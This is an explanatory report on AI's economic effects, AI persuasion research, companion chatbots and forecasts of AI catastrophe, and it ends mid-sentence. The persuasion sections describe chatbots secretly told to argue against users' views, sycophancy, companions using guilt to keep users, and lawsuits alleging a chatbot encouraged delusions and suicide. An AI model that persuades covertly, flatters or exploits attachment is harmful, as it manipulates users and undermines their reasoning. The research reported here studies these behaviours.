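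Even the economists' forecasts for rapid progress have precedents. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Labour force participation was 62% in early 2026 and was last below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. By comparing the slow and rapid forecasts, Karger and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs. Most of the rest comes from ageing.

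The economists also expected the typical household to gain much less than the economy as a whole. If progress is rapid, their forecasts imply that the economy would be about 2.3 times its present size in 2050, but median household income would be $100,000, only 24% above its 2023 level after inflation. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. These median forecasts come from separate questions and may not fit together exactly, but they suggest that most of the gains would go to people who are already rich.

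### Disagreement about effects, not arrival

Economists' growth forecasts may differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how a given level of capability will affect growth. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this and found that most of it is about the effects on growth.

They explain their method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by those chances, A's forecast is 4.4% and B's is about 2.8%. Most of that gap would close if they agreed on the chance of rapid progress.

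The middle half of the real economists gave rapid progress a 7% to 20% chance. The median economist thought it would raise growth by only about one percentage point by 2030, so moving from 7% to 20% changes expected growth by little more than 0.1 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts assuming rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range more than ten times as wide.

A variance decomposition does the same accounting for the whole group. Variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean. The researchers pooled the forecasts by imagining that they picked a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's range. They combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and calculated how much each source adds to the total variance. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

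| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's arrival and its economic effects together accounts for 16.4% of the variance, nearly all of it from disagreement about the effects. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance and disagreement about arrival for 0.2%.

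This result wouldn't hold in every group. If economists expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the difference between a 7% and a 20% chance of such progress would change their forecasts by more than three percentage points. Two people may also imagine different machines when they think of "rapid" progress, and the method then counts their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because the economists' written reasons showed that most had understood the scenarios similarly.

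### From 0.1 points to 30% a year

Published forecasts range far more widely than these medians. Karger and colleagues report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses his work as the basis for a "modest growth" scenario in which AI raises world growth from 2.07% to 2.19% a year. It contrasts this with the view of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

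Compounding makes such differences enormous. The table shows what a household income of $50,000 would become if it grew at the same rate for 25 years.

| Yearly growth | Income after 25 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $82,000 | 35 years |
| 4% | $133,000 | 18 years |
| 10% | $542,000 | 7 years |

At 30% the household would have $35 million. An extra 0.12 points a year would leave it only about 3% richer than it would otherwise be.

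The low and high forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much human work AI can replace. Acemoglu estimates which tasks AI can take over profitably and how much it saves on each. For example, if AI halved the cost of tasks that make up 4% of the economy, total costs would fall by about 2%, with no further gain. He finds that most tasks AI could take over are of low value or hard to automate reliably. People still do everything else, so their labour remains scarce.

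In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume instead that AI can flexibly replace human labour. Today a country can invest in more machines, but it can't add workers in the same way, and each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can add both machines and AI workers. Doubling both then doubles output and the amount available to invest, so growth needn't slow down.

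Growth becomes explosive if the larger economy also produces more new ideas. Suppose that each doubling of machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2.2 instead of 2. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes 9.1, the one after that 8.3, and so on. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into 110 years. A real economy would run out of land, energy or something else, so the example only suggests that growth could speed up a great deal before it reached those limits. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour exists.

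Even a few tasks that only people can do would limit the gains from AI. If a job has ten equal steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the job gets ten times faster and no more. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

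Acemoglu and the explosive-growth theorists can both be right, because they describe different kinds of AI. The surveyed economists are harder to reconcile with the theorists, because they forecast growth of only 3.5% even in the rapid scenario, where AI exceeds people at most mental and physical tasks. They may think that the remaining tasks would limit growth, or that people would be slow to adopt AI. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's prominent charts of past growth may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates.

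### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case for gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean it will matter little. They reject the idea that AI is akin to a separate species that would transform society by its own power.

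They argue that people gain from a technology only when they use it, and that several slow steps lie between a new capability and its widespread use. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. The next language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built with it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool and change how they work. Better models speed up the first step but do much less to speed up the last.

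In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent for AI. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners redesigned their buildings and work around many small motors.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that people may not use AI even when it is available to them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. US air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay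 is obvious. AI may also speed up work without benefiting society. For example, the lawyers on both sides of a case could write twice as many documents without resolving any more disputes.

Some barriers to adoption can be removed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Product design had been limiting use, and OpenAI could change it in a single release, whereas laws, professional rules and the layout of hospitals take longer to change.

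Kapoor and Narayanan's view is difficult to test. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a breakthrough such as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't count against them. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, and they say their thesis is "almost tautological" to people who share it. They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, which looks doubtful now that specialised systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Economic statistics would be a fairer test of their main claim. In May 2026 they noted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted that growth and employment still looked normal. They also said that their argument about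 slow adoption doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change.

### If AI speeds up research itself

People who expect explosive growth reply that AI can improve AI, and that an AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems do the work of researchers and build better AI, which then does more research.

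Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling then arrives sooner than the last if it needs less than twice as much research, and later if it needs more. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought compares the past rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would make the loop speed up.

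One weakness of the comparison is that the computing power available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, and a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips would lack that help. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that twice as many researchers may not finish in half the time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives better software about a 50% chance of sustaining the acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip designs and 80% for building more chips.

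*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the paper about this condition, because they expect law and organisations to determine how quickly automation spreads.

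Narayanan and Kapoor have since become more open to this possibility. In September 2025 they thought the AI community was nowhere close to self-improving AI. They argued that it would not lead to superintelligence in any case, because a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility he takes seriously. He still denied that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study self-improvement,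 the spread of AI and the bottlenecks between them. They now call advanced AI "transformative", but expect human and organisational change to determine how fast the transformation happens.

### As important as electricity

Answers to LEAP's question about AI's overall importance show how far opinion has moved. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

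The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in summer 2025 where AI would stand by 2040, and repeated the question in April and May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The level superforecasters chose most often rose from 7 to 8.

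On average, the experts in 2026 gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Level 8, the most likely outcome, is the one to which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI. The experts gave the same combined chance to levels 9 and 10, at which AI would matter as much as agriculture or more. A higher average is not necessarily a more hopeful forecast, because the scale measures only the size of AI's effects and a catastrophe would also score highly.

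## The claim that AI will manipulate unprepared people

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The two developments that worried the most researchers were both about what people believe.

| Possible development | Researchers who called it a substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
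| False information spreads easily, for example through deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings) | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

More than 30% of the researchers gave the same ratings to each of the other six: unjust decisions by biased systems, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals, less contact between people, mass economic powerlessness, a smaller human role in decisions, and a loss of meaning once machines do nearly all work. The ratings don't show whether the researchers thought a development was likely or only thought it would be terrible if it happened.

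In the same month, Altman predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. In October 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over a great many people at once, possibly including him. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes both men and argues that such persuasion has not yet appeared outside experiments.

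### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Felix Simon studies the social effects of AI at Oxford. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process. He has deception in mind, which means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, but guilt, flattery and exhaustion can also exploit a person's reasoning without any false statements.

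Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they are right. It can strengthen whatever view the user already holds, but it doesn't push anyone towards a particular view. Emotional dependence is harmful reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company.

These are hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot changes a woman's vote by telling her ten true facts about a candidate. If she knows that it is arguing for one side and can check what it tells her, this is persuasion. If she thinks the answer is neutral, but the company behind the chatbot has told it to leave out ten facts that point the other way, she is reasoning well from evidence the company has rigged. A campaign leaflet is just as one-sided, but she knows which side it comes from.

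If the ten facts are false, it matters who knew they were false. A company that tells its chatbot to lie is deceiving her. If the model gets the facts wrong by accident, nobody set out to deceive her, though she may still vote the same way. A developer who trains a chatbot to be persuasive, knowing that this will make it less accurate, falls somewhere between these cases.

A companion chatbot might respond to a goodbye by telling its user how lonely it will be. A human friend could say the same without manipulating anyone, because the friend's loneliness would be real and a reason to stay. If a company keeps such lines because they make users stay in the app longer, it is exploiting guilt and attachment for money. The case is less clear when users have asked for a clingy character, much as readers choose a sad novel.

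The prediction of mass manipulation will come true only if AI can change beliefs better or more cheaply than people and older media, people are unable to notice or resist this, and the combined effects harm society. The evidence that AI can out-argue people is now strong, but the evidence of harm to society is much weaker.

### Changing beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported one of the first striking results on AI persuasion, a benign one, from experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which answered that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect persisted two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also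 fell.

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiments don't show that AI did better than a person could have. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that no group talked to a human instead of the AI.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) compared the persuasiveness of GPT-4 with that of people. In the study, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent received personal information about the participant. GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards by 82%, compared with debates between people. If human opponents increase agreement half the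 time, GPT-4 would do so nearly 65% of the time. Without personal information, the increase in the odds was only 21%, which could easily be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues saw this as evidence that AI can use personal data to target people. A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, but using personal data to tailor arguments did little. The two studies may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each condition, and their 82% estimate could plausibly have been anything from 26% to 161%, so their results with and without personal data may not differ much.

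Simon reports that conversations in the larger study moved people an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41% to 52% more effective than a fixed message. The most persuasive instruction to the models was to pack the conversation with facts. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on this study and the conspiracy experiments, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The models may become less accurate because they run out of good facts when they have to keep producing them.

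Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether talking to an AI changes voters' preferences during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations, which lasted three to five rounds, changed people's preferences several times as much as typical political advertisements do, according to Tadepalli. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

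### AI against expert persuaders

Until 2026, most comparisons of AI and human persuasion used ordinary members of the public. Tadepalli cites a review that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited the best human persuaders they could find, offered them prizes of up to £1,000, and had them compete with leading AI models to change people's views on ten British policy questions. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

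The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
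| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So AI may be no better than a champion debater at choosing arguments, and win by making more of them.

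AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers asked 2,782 people from the policy experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on donations when people were given a new chance to donate. The conspiracy experiments found a more lasting effect, though the follow-up there was after only two months. Another possible reason is that a good rebuttal can permanently remove the evidence for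 a belief, while people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI would cost a campaign $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the words costs almost nothing, but the campaign still has to pay to reach the voter, which limits the saving.

### Whether people can resist

If people are unprepared, it is at most partly because they don't know that a chatbot may be trying to change their minds. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still persuaded many of them.

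People might also be unprepared because they can't judge what the chatbot tells them, and the evidence on this is more worrying. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were false with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. With 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, hardly anyone could have checked them all.

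Labelling AI as AI may not protect people from manipulation. In the studies reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant argued with a language model, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said they saw no point in trying to change an AI's opinions because those opinions seemed fixed. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their political views harder. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling AI-written messages did not make them less persuasive.

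A warning about motives works better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans. The warning, a few sentences long, said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone may have instructed the model to persuade them or to stress one side. Participants then talked to a model about housing policy or one of fifteen other political questions. The views of participants who weren't warned moved by about 8 points out of 100, and the warning cut this roughly in half. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

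The participants read the warning just before the conversation, when it was most likely to help. If every chat carried a notice, people might soon start clicking it away, and a school lesson would have to work months later without a reminder. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether a warning would weaken helpful persuasion, such as the conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs. The ideal lesson would make people harder to fool without making them less open to accurate information, which is more difficult than making them suspicious.

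### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Sceptics accept that chatbots can change minds in experiments, but Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to discuss politics with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, which few people would otherwise choose to do.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who all used the same assistant for four weeks. The researchers then secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end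 of the eight weeks some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument by an AI assistant moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by about one percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

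The covert assistant rarely had a chance to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40% of the people who had it never saw it mention basic income. But this explains only part of the weak result. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations on those people, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The assistant also had to be brief to stay hidden. It typically wrote 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

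It didn't stay entirely hidden, as people who had it were slightly more likely to find the service biased and less willing to recommend the service. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would be easier to detect. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could watch for such a change by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions.

In May 2025 Grok, Musk's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The steering was clumsy, and people noticed at once.

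AI also has few opportunities to sway voters in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive AI, so any large effects should already be visible.

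### How far the sceptics' case goes

The sceptics have the better evidence about elections so far, but the covert experiment used a mild method. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, and such training made a large difference in the 2025 study. Participants knew they were in a study and had used the service for only a month before the covert phase began. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could decide a close election.

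Persuasion could also take forms that no one has tested well. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies as persuasion. Linch finds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking, but concludes that current AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world.

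Simon, who thinks AI is unlikely to decide elections soon, warns in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that it could gradually wear down trust in institutions. If people learn that any recording may be fake and any helpful answer may be an advertisement, they may stop believing true things as well. This harm wouldn't show up as a swing between candidates or in an experiment that measures opinions on one policy.

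Mass persuasion might also do some good. In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford is encouraged by the finding that models persuade best with facts and evidence. He recognises that each side could race to find, twist or invent facts, but doubts that facts would lose all their value. Human campaigners mislead people too, so whether voters end up better informed depends partly on what AI replaces.

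The most important reply to the sceptics is that AI could have a large effect without superhuman skill if people came to spend as much time with it as they do with friends and partners. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay by Beth Barnes, accepts that short conversations with strangers rarely change people in important ways. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, because people trust them and spend so much time with them. An AI companion would not have to wait for an opening, as the covert assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment did, because it already has its user's attention.

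### Companions and loneliness

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was middling.

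About 93% of them had at least one strong friendship in person, so the survey doesn't suggest that AI has replaced friends for most of them. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. Moving to a new town, for example, might make a teenager lonely and also lead them to a chatbot.

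An experiment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to AI. The participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The statistical evidence is also modest. Chance alone would produce a difference in loneliness at least as large as the one after the first two weeks about 3% of the time.

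Companionship can't explain most of this result, because 84% of the participants used AI mainly to get things done. Some of them said they had asked other people for help when they didn't have AI. A student who asks a chatbot about an essay instead of a classmate loses a conversation that might have moved on to other things. AI may have left these users lonelier without anyone manipulating them. In the 2023 survey, researchers were more likely to express extreme concern about manipulation of the public than about people spending less time with one another.

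### Lawsuits over delusions and suicide

The most serious claims about chatbots come from lawsuits, and courts have not yet decided most of them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

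Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

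A record of a conversation can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. More than a billion people use AI, so some users would become delusional or die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on them. To find out whether chatbots raise these risks, researchers would have to compare people who use them more with similar people who use them less.

The persuasion experiments can't settle this either. They measure average effects, and a chatbot that leaves nearly everyone unharmed could still be disastrous for one person in 100,000. In most of the experiments, the AI also argued against what people already believed. A sycophantic chatbot does harm by agreeing, for example when it confirms someone's growing belief that strangers are following him instead of questioning it.

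### Rules for companion apps

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

The procedure for suicidal users addresses the danger that the lawsuits describe. The reminder that a companion is a machine may do less, because most users already know that and become attached anyway. A reminder to take a break at least interrupts the conversation. A stricter rule could forbid companions from using guilt to stop people leaving. Regulators could check this by saying goodbye to a chatbot many times and reading the replies.

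Rules for companion apps would also miss much of what Zhao and colleagues found, because their participants mostly used a general assistant for everyday tasks. Even a regulator that bans chatbots from begging users to stay can hardly prevent them from being easier to ask than a classmate.

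## Threats to civilisation short of extinction

A "threat to civilisation" from advanced AI can mean mass death, the failure of infrastructure such as power grids, lasting authoritarian rule, or a gradual loss of human influence over institutions. People could recover from some of these much more easily than from others.

### Which losses people could recover from

Societies have recovered from mass death before. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier size. But the survivors kept farms, courts and universities running, and the Renaissance began in the same century.

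Engineers can usually repair infrastructure. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and most of them had power again within two days. A failure that lasted for months could itself cause mass death, because cities store little food and hospitals would soon run out of fuel for their generators.

Authoritarian regimes have fallen when foreign armies defeated them, when their own soldiers or officials stopped obeying, or when a ruler died and his successors fought one another. A worldwide regime with no foreign enemies and no human soldiers would be much harder to remove.

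People can reverse a gradual loss of influence early on, when companies can still rehire staff and voters can still change the law. The loss becomes permanent once people lack the skills, money or political power to reverse it, and they may not notice when that happens.

### How likely experts think mass death is

In LEAP's ninth round (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about harms of very different sizes, starting with an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming that such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the experts, that works out to an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

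Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Many plane crashes have killed more than 50 people, so a disaster of this size need not threaten civilisation. The panel gave much lower probabilities to AI directly causing a global catastrophe, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The table shows the median expert's forecasts.

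| AI-caused global catastrophe | If AI progress by 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress is associated with five times as much risk by 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as much by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into requiring safeguards. Speed may not cause all of the extra risk, because AI is more likely to advance rapidly if governments have chosen not to restrain it.

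The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Institute divided each expert's figure for AI by the same expert's figure for all causes, and the median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. But this argument stretches the question, which was about catastrophes that AI directly causes. If generals used AI to plan a nuclear war they would have fought anyway, AI would not have caused it.

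Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports far more alarming results, but it defines catastrophe much more broadly. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The survey asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including cyberattacks and the centralisation of power.

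The wider definition may not explain the whole difference. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85%. They overlap, which lowers the figure, but the LEAP experts' forecasts imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills even 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Asking about 24 dangers one by one may also lead people to give them a higher total probability than if they were asked about all of them together.

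### Combining the scenarios into one probability

A forecaster can't calculate an overall chance of catastrophe from the scenario forecasts without knowing how likely each scenario is, and the panel's predicted vote shares don't show this. The blogger titotal pointed out the problem and recommends asking for the probability directly.

The example below uses the average probabilities that economists gave in Karger and colleagues' survey. These probabilities are only illustrative, because different people forecast the catastrophes. The Institute's summary gives no figure for moderate progress, so the 4% is an assumption.

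| AI progress by 2030 | Probability of the scenario | Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2% | 0.78% |
| Moderate | 47% | 4% (assumed) | 1.88% |
| Rapid | 14% | 10% | 1.40% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.06% |

The overall chance is about 4%. Rapid progress accounts for a third of that, though it has only a 14% chance of happening. The total would fall to 3.1% if the figure assumed for moderate progress were as low as the one for slow progress, and rise to 6.9% if it were as high as the one for rapid progress. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would add only 0.8 percentage points to the total.

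The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' unconditional figure for 2100 as 5%. That is close to the result above, but many other combinations of weights would also give about 5%.

Medians from a group combine only roughly, because they can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters all think that an AI catastrophe can happen only if progress is rapid:

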